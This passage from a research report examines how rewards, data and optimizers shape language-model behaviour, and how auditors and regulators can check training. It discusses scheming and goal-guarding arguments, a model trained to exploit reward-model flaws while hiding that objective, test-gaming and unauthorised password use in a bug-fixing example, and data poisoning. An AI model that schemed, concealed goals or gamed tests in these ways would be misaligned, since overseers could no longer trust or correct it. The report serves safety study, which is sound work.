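The audit is good evidence that the reward encouraged mentions of goblins under the Nerdy instructions. It is harder to tell how much of the later spread came from reinforcement learning and how much from reused answers. The habit also spread unevenly across personalities. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, according to PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, mentions rose 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, but fell under Efficient and Professional. This doesn't fully match the near-equal growth that OpenAI saw during training, though people who choose different personalities may also ask different questions.

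Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested this kind of spread in small models with proper controls. They fine-tuned a Qwen model and a Llama model on four habits, one of which was mentioning goblins. They trained a separate model for each habit under each of 15 system prompts (standing instructions), or 120 models in all. For each one, they measured

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts.

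The researchers also measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its usual state before fine-tuning. Habits learned under more distant prompts tended to stay narrower. The average correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. In one test with a "Playful Mentor" prompt, the goblin habit had a narrowness of 61.9 points, meaning it mostly appeared under that prompt. When the researchers first taught a model to mention goblins without a special prompt, the goblin habit it later learned under other prompts spread almost everywhere, and average narrowness across three prompts fell from 63.5 points to 4.8.

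If larger models behave similarly, a habit that already appears in a model's ordinary answers could spread more easily in the next round of training. However, the models tested learned from examples rather than rewards. Zhao and colleagues also caution that distance can be used to rank prompts by how narrowly a habit will stay confined, but not to predict exactly how far it will spread.

### Grading the reasoning by accident

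In the third case, OpenAI knew about a training error and had to determine whether it had done any harm. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Developers read it for signs of misbehaviour and often try not to reward or penalize its contents, because that could make it less informative. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of the language models it used to grade outputs during reinforcement learning had access to the chain of thought. It discovered the error by building a system that scans past training runs for this problem.

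Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw an early draft of the disclosure and published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. According to this review, the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar mistake that Anthropic had made, which affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview.

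OpenAI looked for an effect in several ways:

- It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not. They agreed about as often as two graders that could not see it and had slightly different instructions.
- It measured how informative the reasoning was over the affected part of training, using tests it had introduced in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). The score stayed fairly constant.
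- It repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on that score. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- It ran experiments that graded the reasoning on purpose. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models, and none of them substantially changed the properties that OpenAI measured.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI that a substantial effect was unlikely. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. He still worried that a very small effect on the grades might matter in a very large training run. Two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time, so the comparison could easily miss a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning. One per cent of the affected attempts is 0.015% of all attempts. If the whole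 run used ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses, that share would be 1.5 billion tokens, which could be more reinforcement learning than almost any published experiment on the question has used.

The tests could also miss a change in something rare. The reviewer roughly estimated a 3% chance that the error had made the models less likely to mention misaligned goals or other worrying things in their reasoning. This is not an estimate of the chance that the models have such goals.

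OpenAI added information to its post in response to questions from Redwood Research, but some of its claims still depend on evidence it has not published. Redwood says the post would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI had reported only favourable results.

### What the full recipe could have revealed

The cases differ in how strongly the evidence connects training to behaviour.

| | GPT-4o update | Goblins | Graded reasoning |
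|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected cause | A reward from user ratings, combined with other changes | A reward for a playful style, then reuse of model-written text | Graders that could see the reasoning |
| Effect on behaviour | Clear | Clear | None found |
| Main evidence | Timing of the update; users' liking for agreeable answers | The reward's scores for answers to the same tasks | Comparison of graders; repeated training of GPT-5.4 Instant |
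| Most useful missing test | Retraining without the new reward | Retraining without the playful-style reward | Repeating the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking and checking for rare changes |

Someone who read the full training recipe for the GPT-4o update could probably have predicted the direction of the change. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarizes work by Sharma and colleagues, first published in 2023, which found that people often gave higher ratings to answers that matched their stated views. Training on such ratings could make models less truthful. Cheng and colleagues later found, in experiments with 2,405 participants, that validating advice made people less willing to repair their conflicts with others, but they still preferred and trusted the assistants that gave it. This makes A/B tests a poor safeguard here. A forecaster could not have used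 any of this to predict the size of the effect, because it depended on the balance between the old and new rewards.

It might have been easier to predict that the flattery would extend to many topics. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to be sycophantic or give unsafe advice on one topic and then tested them on others. The rates p of the behaviour on two topics approximately followed

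Φ⁻¹(p on the new topic) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p on the training topic),

where α and β are fitted constants and Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. For sycophancy, the two rates were about equal, so a model that flattered users in 40% of its answers to legal questions would do so in about 40% of its answers on sport. Unsafe advice usually spread less. Changing the learning rate, weight decay or length of training mostly raised or lowered both rates together. When the researchers predicted the results for a model left out of the fit, the median R² (the share of variance explained) was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. However, a forecaster must first measure the rate on the training topic, which means training the model.

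The goblins would have been much harder to foresee from a description of the recipe, which would have mentioned a reward for playful style but not that this reward gave higher scores to answers mentioning creatures. A developer could have found this before training by using the reward to score a large set of answers and listing the most common words in the high-scoring ones. Unlike most of the forecasting methods described earlier, this would not have required anyone to think of goblins first. But the developer would still have had to guess which of the listed words would become a habit and spread.

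Reading the planned recipe would not have revealed the error in the graded-reasoning case, because the error was a departure from the plan. Someone would have had to check what the graders received. Redwood Research suggests that inspecting 100 random samples would probably have caught Anthropic's error. The chance that those 100 include at least one affected sample is 99.98% if 8% of all samples are affected, and 78% if 1.5% are. But finding the error would not have shown how it affected the model.

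All the causes OpenAI identified or suspected were rewards or data. This partly supports James Betker's view that the dataset determines behaviour, particularly if "data" includes the scores used to choose which of its own answers a model learns from. None of the accounts lists the optimizer, the learning rate or the seed as a cause.

But comparing one version of a model with the next can reveal only causes that changed between them. If OpenAI used the same optimizer for both versions, the optimizer could have affected how both behaved without explaining the difference between them. None of these accounts describes keeping the rewards the same and changing the optimizer, and Mukherjee and colleagues used AdamW in every run.

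Evidence suggests that other parts of the training procedure can affect how far a habit spreads. When Zhao and colleagues taught the Qwen model to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it also mentioned them in 39.4% of its answers under other prompts. Adding a penalty for changing how the model behaves when it has no special prompt cut that rate to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose from 56% to 61%.

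## Arguments that infer a model's motives from its training

OpenAI could trace the goblin habit because a word is easy to count. Motives are harder to trace, because a model that wants to help and one that only wants to appear helpful may give the same answers in every test. Some researchers therefore use a description of an advanced model's training to infer what it would probably want. Much of this work concerns scheming, which Carlsmith defines in *Scheming AIs* (2023) as performing well in training to gain power later, for the model itself or for other AIs.

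### What scheming requires

Carlsmith considers a model that developers train first on text and then by reinforcement learning on varied real-world tasks. He assumes that it pursues goals, meaning that it makes and carries out plans based on a picture of the world. Such a model would scheme only if it also had:

1. situational awareness, which means knowing that it is in training and what the training rewards;
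2. a beyond-episode goal, which means caring about results that come after the episode (the period over which training pushes it to earn reward);
3. a belief that earning reward now will help it or other AIs gain power, and that this will serve its goal.

Carlsmith expects situational awareness by default in models that work with live internet access, but he is much less sure about the rest. A beyond-episode goal could arise by chance, since goals may not come with time limits, but training penalizes such a goal whenever it leads the model to give up reward now for something later. Gradient descent might also create the goal because the goal motivates high scores, but it would have to do so through tiny changes to the weights that each raise the reward. Carlsmith considers this a serious but not decisive obstacle.

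The usual explanation for the third requirement is goal-guarding. Training would change the model's goals if it scored badly, so it scores well to protect them until they can have more influence. This assumes that high scores protect goals, but training keeps adjusting the weights of a model that already scores well. Carlsmith imagines someone who stacks bricks for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine constantly rewires their brain to make them stack better. They might end up caring more about bricks than about the charity. Many other long-term goals would also lead a schemer to behave the same way, so rewarding that behavior doesn't preserve its original goal.

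Goal-guarding also assumes that AIs with the surviving goals will gain enough power to justify the effort. A model too weak to escape human control would have to influence its successors' goals, which is a very indirect route to power. Carlsmith discusses versions of the story that avoid some of these problems. For example, different AIs might have similar values by default or agree to share power, so a model could lose its own goal and still have a reason to scheme. He finds several of these versions more speculative.

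### Counting goals and measuring their simplicity

Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A non-schemer will earn high reward only if it wants coins, something that closely tracks coins in training, or the reward itself. A schemer could want to maximize paperclips, staples, or happiness, and would collect coins as a means to any of these goals. According to the strict counting argument, training will probably produce a schemer because far more schemer-like goals than non-schemer-like goals lead to high reward.

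Carlsmith doesn't rely on this version, because training may favour one kind of model over another. Similarly, if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of restaurants is a poor guide to where he ate. Carlsmith relies more on what he calls the hazy counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He admits that this argument is informal and unprincipled.

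The disagreement is easier to see as a formula. Let N_S be the number of possible schemers that earn high reward and N_O the number of other models that do. Let w_S and w_O be the average probability that training selects any one model of each kind. Then

odds of a schemer = (N_S / N_O) × (w_S / w_O).

Counting possible goals gives only the initial ratio of schemer-like goals to others. As a toy example, Carlsmith supposes that this ratio is 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. If each training step halved it, 100 steps would bring it to 1 to 1, and large runs have hundreds of thousands of steps. But a step can halve the ratio only if the step favours non-schemers. If both kinds of model earn exactly the same reward, only inductive bias can favour one over the other.

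The simplicity argument is about the second ratio. If training favours models that use fewer parameters to store their goals, schemers have an advantage, because almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, including the simplest. Carlsmith expects this advantage to be tiny, because a capable model already needs concepts such as honesty and reward, so its goal only has to point to one of them. Pointing to one of 2⁵⁰ concepts takes about 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

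Scheming also takes extra computation, because the model must work out that high scores serve its goal and keep checking whether it can safely stop pretending. In another toy calculation, Carlsmith supposes that a network can perform at most 10,000 sequential steps of computation per input and that a schemer uses ten of them for this reasoning. That is at least 0.1% of its sequential computation, and he guesses that this matters more than the parameters that scheming saves. The comparison is rough because nobody knows how much reward a model loses for each missing step or parameter.

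This disadvantage is one of his main reasons for comfort, and developers could increase it. They could put models under time pressure, make them reason in readable text, or set traps that look like chances to escape. They could also train against long-term goals before models become situationally aware.

Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25%, but only for a model that is coherently goal-directed, situationally aware and somewhat better than humans. He assumes that developers trained it with the standard methods of 2023 on varied, long-horizon, real-world tasks. He says the number is a gut estimate. Someone who accepted it but saw only a 40% chance that training would produce such a model would put the overall probability of a schemer of this kind at 10%.

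### The objection from overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. Of the functions that fit the training data, far more fail on new inputs than work on them. Their example is a network trained on 992 sums of two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions get all the training examples right. Almost all of these functions get most other sums wrong, yet trained networks do learn to generalize.

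Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. By rewarding failure on held-out data, Goldstein's team produced networks with near-perfect training accuracy that did no better than chance on test data. Some of these networks had weights close to those found by ordinary training, which reached 98.5% test accuracy. Ordinary training is therefore more likely to produce some of the functions that fit the data than others.

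Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome unless there is a reason to favour some. The answer depends on how one divides up the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks a random midpoint. Similarly, counting goals can give a different answer from counting weight settings, and neither count may match how training selects a model. The post still accepts counting as some evidence, but considers it weaker the further the count is from how training works.

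Belrose and Pope put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less. They argue that a "goal" is a description people give to patterns of behaviour, not a separate part of the network that training could set to almost anything, so it makes no sense to treat training as a draw from a set of goals. They also argue that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape.

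Defenders of the hazy argument reply that overfitting was a reasonable worry before anyone had evidence about how large networks generalize. That evidence shows that training favours some property shared by networks that generalize, but a schemer may have that property too, since it pursues the same goal during training and afterwards. To use this evidence against scheming, critics need to say what the property is and show that schemers lack it.

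The other answer is to count with a better measure, the number of weight settings that produce a given function. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. A simple function leaves many details of the weights free, so more weight settings produce it. Counting weight settings therefore predicts that networks will generalize, but it could still predict that they will end up with unintended goals.

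In reply, another commenter pointed to a video-game agent studied by Langosco and colleagues. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a few per cent of training episodes fixed this. This shows that a little data can separate two goals that lead to different actions in training. It is weaker evidence about scheming, because a competent schemer would collect the coin wherever it was.

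The overfitting example is a strong objection to the strict counting argument, but it doesn't justify a figure as low as 0.1%. Refuting one reason to expect scheming doesn't show that scheming is very unlikely. Showing that would require direct evidence about inductive bias, which Belrose and Pope's essay covers only briefly.

### The behavioral selection model

In December 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model, which treats a motive as something that can gain or lose influence over an AI's actions. Reinforcement learning favours motives that lead to rewarded behaviour, because it strengthens whatever produced that behaviour. When motives fit the training equally well, their relative likelihood depends on a prior. The prior covers everything else that affects how likely a motive is, such as habits learned in pretraining, simplicity, speed and the number of goals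 that would have the same effect.

Under this model, three kinds of motive can fit training as well as possible. An AI could want reward itself, or something closely tied to it. It could be a schemer, wanting something it can get only by keeping its influence after training. Or it could have a patchwork of narrower motives, such as passing tests when it writes code and pleasing the grader when it chats. If the reward has flaws, the motives the developers intended may fit less well than any of these.

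Different motives can produce the same behavior in training. For example, a developer might train a model to fix bugs, giving it 1 point if its program passes all the tests and 0 if not. In training, a program passes exactly when it does what the user asked. The model might want to give users working programs, to pass tests, or to control as many computers as possible. In the last case, it would pass tests because the developer releases only models that score well. If the model were equally skilled in each case, it would write the same programs and earn the same reward in training, and its behavior would differ only in new situations.

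| Situation after training | Wants working programs | Wants to pass tests | Wants to control computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty test rejects the correct program | Keeps the correct program and reports the test | Writes a wrong program that passes | Does whatever will keep the developer's trust |
| The model finds a password for another company's server | Ignores it | Uses it only if that helps to pass a test | Uses it if it expects to get away with it |

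Suppose that the three motives start with 60%, 30% and 10% of the influence over the model's actions. Each round of training multiplies each motive's share by the average reward it earns, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. If all the tests are accurate, the shares stay the same however long training lasts.

Suppose 2% of the training tasks have a faulty test. The motive to write working programs then receives an average reward of 0.98, while the other two still receive 1. After 100 rounds, its share has fallen from 60% to about 17%. The motive to pass tests has about 63% and the motive to control computers about 21%, still a ratio of three to one. The faulty tests explain the intended motive's decline, but the ratio between the other two comes only from the prior.

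Developers also test finished models to choose among them. A test could offer a high score for doing something plainly harmful, which might expose a model whose only motive is to pass tests. A schemer would have a reason to refuse if it thought that accepting would stop its release. Repeated testing and retraining could therefore remove other bad motives and leave the most competent schemers.

The behavioral selection model works less well when the outcome depends heavily on the order of events in training. For example, a few early penalties could stop an AI from trying a certain kind of cheating again, even though a subtler version would earn more reward. The behavioral selection model also leaves out changes after training, such as an AI revising its goals by reflecting on them or picking up ideas from a memory it shares with other copies.

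### Why good data may not be enough

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) agree with part of James Betker's view. They argue that training data shapes a model's internal structure, that this structure determines how the model behaves on new inputs, and that most alignment methods work by changing the data. But developers can't yet predict what structure a dataset will produce, partly because of the underspecification described earlier.

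They also argue that training could produce the wrong behaviour even if the intended behaviour fits the data better than anything else. Their argument uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers neural networks. It compares a simple solution U, such as a shortcut that obeys the developer's rules on most inputs, with a more complex solution V that always obeys them. After n training examples, a Bayesian learner's odds are approximately

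log [P(U) / P(V)] ≈ C log n − G n,

where C is how much more complex V is and G is how much lower its average loss is. The measure of complexity, called the local learning coefficient, is lower for solutions that sit in broad basins of the loss surface. The learner prefers the shortcut as long as n / log n is less than C / G.

With the invented values C = 50 and G = 0.01, the shortcut wins until there are about 54,500 examples. Halving G to 0.005 raises that number to about 117,000. A shortcut that fails only in rare situations has a small G, because those situations contribute little to the average loss. So it can persist through a lot of training, even if those situations matter most for safety.

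The main weakness is that developers don't train models by Bayesian inference, and gradient descent may not find the most probable solution. The formula also has no term for the optimizer or the learning rate. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments by Carroll and colleagues in which small transformers first moved towards a simpler solution and later settled on a more complex one. This is roughly what the formula would predict if longer training had the same effect as more examples. The simpler solution generalized, while the more complex one relied on memorization. A preference for simplicity can therefore help or harm, depending on which solution is simpler.

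They consider the objection that developers have made good progress by trial and error and may not need a theory. They reply that engineers also built early steam engines by tinkering, but needed thermodynamics to make them safe at higher pressures and temperatures. The comparison is a reason to want a theory of how data shapes models, but it isn't evidence that singular learning theory is the right one.

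### Where the optimizer could change the answer

Someone could check part of each argument from the rewards and the data, but another part depends on how training leads to one solution rather than another.

| Argument | Depends on reward and data | Depends on inductive bias or the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-guarding | Whether a long-term goal costs reward during training | Whether further updates leave the goal intact |
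| Counting | Which goals lead to high reward | How likely training is to reach each one |
| Simplicity | Whether saved parameters or extra reasoning change the reward | Any preference for simple goals apart from their effect on reward |
| Behavioral selection | Which motives earn the most reward | The prior among motives that earn the same |
| *You Are What You Eat* | How much loss a shortcut adds | How complex each solution is for that network, and whether gradient descent acts like a Bayesian learner |

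The base model probably strongly affects the trained model's motives, because pretraining supplies the concepts and habits that reinforcement learning then strengthens or weakens. Two developers who used the same rewards on different base models could therefore produce models with different motives.

The role of the optimizer is less clear. Carlsmith, Belrose and Pope, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues all write about SGD, but developers often train large language models with AdamW or Muon. We can't tell from the margin theorems whether this difference matters here, because they don't specify which goals a solution would represent. Belrose and Pope's point about functions that change little with their inputs could also depend on the optimizer, and Ma and colleagues' bounds for image classifiers are weak evidence that it does.

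The learning rate could affect goal-guarding, since larger updates might change a model's goal more even if its scores stayed the same. None of these authors tests this. Researchers could start with something like the bug-fixing task, using only accurate tests in training and changing one setting at a time. They would train several models with each optimizer, learning rate and seed, then give them faulty tests. If the share of models that wrote wrong programs to pass those tests depended on the optimizer, a forecast based only on the rewards and data would miss part of the cause. Researchers would learn less about scheming from this experiment, because a schemer might recognize the faulty tests as a trap.

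## What training records offer auditors and replicators

An auditor who can't infer a model's motives from its training may still want the training record (the recipe, data, logs and saved checkpoints). Auditors could use it to decide where to test for bad behaviour or to help explain a fault already found. Outsiders could use it to check a developer's claims about the training. The most ambitious use would be to approve a model on the record alone, without testing it.

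The evidence supports using training records to decide what to test and to explain faults. Using them to check a developer's claims is possible in principle, but it is expensive and the known methods have gaps. No evidence so far supports using them in place of tests. If Chen and colleagues' forecaster of fine-tuning failures is equally accurate on cases that fail and cases that don't, about 11% of the cases it clears will still fail. Such a forecaster would help someone decide what to test first, but a regulator who used it instead of tests would let many failures through.

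### Searching for a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, tested how much different kinds of access help an auditor. They gave a model the objective of getting high scores from reward models (the programs that score answers in reinforcement learning), even where those programs have flaws. First they trained it on invented documents that described 52 such flaws, including a supposed tendency to give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit most of the flaws and not to reveal the objective. The model also exploited flaws that had appeared only in the documents.

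Four teams had three days to find a model's objective, which they hadn't been told. Three of them had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective using a mixture of behavioural tests, interpretability tools and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model, and it failed.

A tester who notices chocolate in a recipe that shouldn't contain any can search the training data for chocolate and find a document that explains it. But the exercise doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the team without the data also lacked the weights. The sample is also very small. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would still be a 25% chance that it was the team without access.

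The planted objective was also unusually easy to find by searching, because the researchers had created it with text that described it. Searching Betley and colleagues' insecure-code examples for text about killing people would have turned up nothing, as would searching the number lists used in subliminal learning for mentions of owls. A record of which model wrote the numbers could still have helped in the second case, because an auditor could then have tested that model for unusual traits and looked for the same ones in the student.

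Explaining a known fault may require more than the training text. To find out why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, OpenAI needed the reward scores and a record of how often the word appeared over the course of training. An archive of only the prompts and documents would have been much less useful.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep a fairly brief training record. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the law as it stood in July 2026, developers must have technical documentation that covers the training and testing process and the evaluation results. Annex XI sets the minimum content, which includes the training methods, the key design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimise, where the data came from and how the developer curated it, and the computing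 power and energy used.

Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. The code comes with a template, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which specifies who may see each item.

| Item (recommended length) | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture (20 words) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training stages and methods (400 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
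| Reasons for key design choices (200 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Types and sources of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained and selected the data (300 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
| How the developer processed the data (300 words) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Amount of data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
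| Computing power used in training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |

Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), the AI Office, which supervises AI for the European Commission, receives the parts of a model's documentation meant for it only on request. National authorities must go through the AI Office. These requests must state their legal basis and cover only what is strictly necessary. Companies that build on the model receive the parts meant for them without asking. They can also request further information they need, which the developer should normally provide within 14 days. Developers who sign the code keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after releasing the model.

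The public gets much less. Developers have to publish a summary of the training content, partly to help copyright holders exercise their rights, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The code encourages them to publish other information but doesn't require it. Developers of open-source models don't have to keep the technical documentation unless the Act classes the model as posing systemic risk.

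The form has eight headings about data and two about the training process. None is for the learning rate, schedule, batch size or seed. A developer could mention these in the 400 words on training methods, since that answer is meant to cover "the relevance of different parameters". But the sample answer includes only the Adam optimizer, the training objectives and the number of passes over the data. Entries modeled on that sample could be identical for Schreiber and Goldstein's two insecure-code versions of GPT-4o, although the one trained at a lower learning rate was much less misaligned.

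The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Enforcement started a year later for new models and starts in August 2027 for models that were already on the market, according to the AI Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left the wording of Article 53 unchanged. The Commission can now demand documents from the developer of a new model, evaluate the model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For safety, the power to evaluate probably matters more than the form, because it lets the Commission test a model instead of relying on a description of it.

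### Regulating the data instead of the model's size

Some critics want the rules to concentrate even more on data. The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* argues that many of the development practices that matter most in the real world concern data. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, go further and object to using model size and training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. They call the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations arbitrary and point out that efficient training methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given result.

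They support this with cases in which a small model beats a large one. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 on a test of picking out objects in images, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. This is fair evidence against using size as a measure of capability, but weaker evidence for the importance of data, because the two models also differ in architecture and training method, and either could explain the gap.

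Gupta and colleagues propose applying existing laws on personal data, classified material and images of child abuse to the contents of training sets. They also want standard documentation for datasets and better automatic filters. Their best argument is that a model is very unlikely to produce a specific piece of information, such as someone's social security number, if it was never in the training data, and a developer can remove it before training. The evidence on memorization supports this argument and their warning that harmful text can affect a model even when it is a tiny part of a huge corpus. Souly and colleagues also support the warning with their finding that 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size they tried.

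The argument is much less convincing for how a model behaves. Gupta and colleagues note that a model can combine harmless facts into something dangerous, and that users can supply new data after training. Filters would also have trouble with number lists that carry a hidden preference. And a rule about data can't distinguish between two training runs on the same data, though such runs sometimes gave very different results in the experiments on fine-tuning and memorization. Gupta and colleagues could accept most of this, since they conclude that regulators should add data to model-based rules rather than replace those rules. The practical disagreement is over which details of the training procedure the rules should also cover.

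### Checking a claimed recipe

Any disclosure rule also depends on whether the disclosure is true. A developer could leave an embarrassing dataset out of the form, and an auditor reading the form would have no way to tell. Jia and colleagues proposed a way to check in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021):

1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, and logs the settings and the data used in each batch.
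2. The auditor chooses some of the intervals, loads the checkpoint at the start of each one and repeats the logged steps.
3. If the result is close enough to the next saved checkpoint, the auditor accepts that interval.

Proof-of-learning checks must accept approximate matches because different hardware rounds numbers differently, and this tolerance is the method's main weakness. Researchers later built false logs that passed the check with less computation than real training requires. Fang and colleagues argue in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023) that a formal guarantee against such forgeries would require progress on open problems in learning theory.

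*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added two defences. The first requires the developer to commit to a random seed in a way an auditor can verify, which makes it harder to choose a convenient starting point or data order afterwards. The second relies on the fact that a model briefly overfits the text it has just seen. If the log lists certain documents just before a checkpoint, the checkpoint should predict them unusually well. This test takes little compute because the auditor only has to run the model, not train it. Together, the paper's checks caught every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature, but small additions to the data remain hard to detect.

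The largest K2-Horizon model gives an idea of the storage and compute needed to audit a training run by repeating parts of it. If its developers had saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the 450,000 steps would be divided into 450 segments. With the weights and AdamW's two running averages stored as 32-bit numbers, each checkpoint would take up about 4.5 terabytes, and all 450 would take up about 2 petabytes. Repeating ten segments would use 2.2% of the compute of the original pretraining. The auditor would also need the weights and the data, which most companies guard closely.

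If someone slipped 250 poisoned documents into the data at random and left them out of the log, they would fall in about 190 of the 450 segments, and ten randomly chosen segments would include at least one of those with a probability above 99%. But rerunning an affected segment might not reveal the poisoning, because one or two documents among its 33.6 billion tokens might change the weights by less than the tolerance. An auditor could be sure of seeing the change only if the rerun were expected to match the original bit for bit, which the OPEN-1B developers designed their training run to allow.

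If all 250 documents were in one segment, the auditor would have only a 2.2% chance of picking it. A 95% chance would require repeating 428 segments, nearly the whole run. An attacker might prefer the final segments because later training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. It would therefore be sensible to always check those and choose the rest at random.

Even a perfect check of the training records would confirm only that the logged steps produced the released weights, so the auditor would still have to find out how the model behaves.

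### Exact copies, new runs and repeated findings

People use "reproducible" to mean at least three different things. A bitwise reproduction gives exactly the same weights. A statistical replication repeats the training with new seeds and checks whether the results have the same average and spread. Replicating a conclusion means that other researchers reach the same finding with their own models, software and settings.

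Bitwise reproduction is technically the strictest kind of reproduction, but it is poor evidence that a finding is true. An exact rerun of seed 42 in the HALDETECT competition entry would have reproduced its false trend. Exact reproduction is useful for catching false logs and for debugging, where an engineer can change one thing and know that any difference comes from that change.

Statistical replication takes more runs. The two invented recipes from the start of the report have averages that differ by 4 points, with a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a replicator would need about nine runs of each recipe. Detecting a 1-point difference would take about 140 runs of each. A replicator also has to know whether the original developer reported a typical run or the best of several.

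A replication can confirm a conclusion without reproducing the original numbers. Schreiber and Goldstein, for example, confirmed emergent misalignment, although its size varied greatly between models and seeds. Wen and colleagues disagreed with Qiu and colleagues about Muon's speed advantage in larger models. Comparing how each project had scaled its settings helped resolve this disagreement, which exact reruns would not have settled. Such a comparison is possible only when researchers publish their settings.

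Fully open projects make all three kinds of work easier. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo models with their training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints. Outsiders can search the data for text a model has reproduced, or continue training from a checkpoint with one setting changed, as Watts and colleagues did when they added sharpness-aware training to OLMo-2-1B. Small omissions can still limit this work. Eichin and colleagues had to simulate the updates of Pythia, another open family, because they lacked the optimizer's internal state.

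Open releases also make statistical replication feasible for small models. By the usual 6ND estimate, training a 1-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10²² operations. A hundred GPUs, each sustaining 400 trillion operations per second, would need about a week. Ten runs would take ten weeks, which is expensive for a university but possible. Until somebody does this, an open release of one run shows only one of the models its recipe could produce, however thoroughly its developers document it.

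### Safety cases before a run continues

So far the auditor has arrived after training, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to development as well as deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

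Several of the guidelines concern the training record. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should review training datasets both by hand and with AI agents, store transcripts of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and keep automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning, which OpenAI had accidentally let them see. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as writing training data or grading answers. Such tracing would have been useful with the goblins, which may have spread partly through reused answers.

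Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. But they would all work for the developer, and the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning.

A safety case for continuing a run can rest on two kinds of claim. The first is a forecast that the model won't try to do serious harm as training continues. Little evidence supports such forecasts. Even an earlier run of the same recipe can be an unreliable guide, since the last safe checkpoint for Qwen3-235B depended on the seed. The second is that an attempt would fail because the developer has isolated the model and is monitoring it. This claim depends much less on predicting what training will produce.

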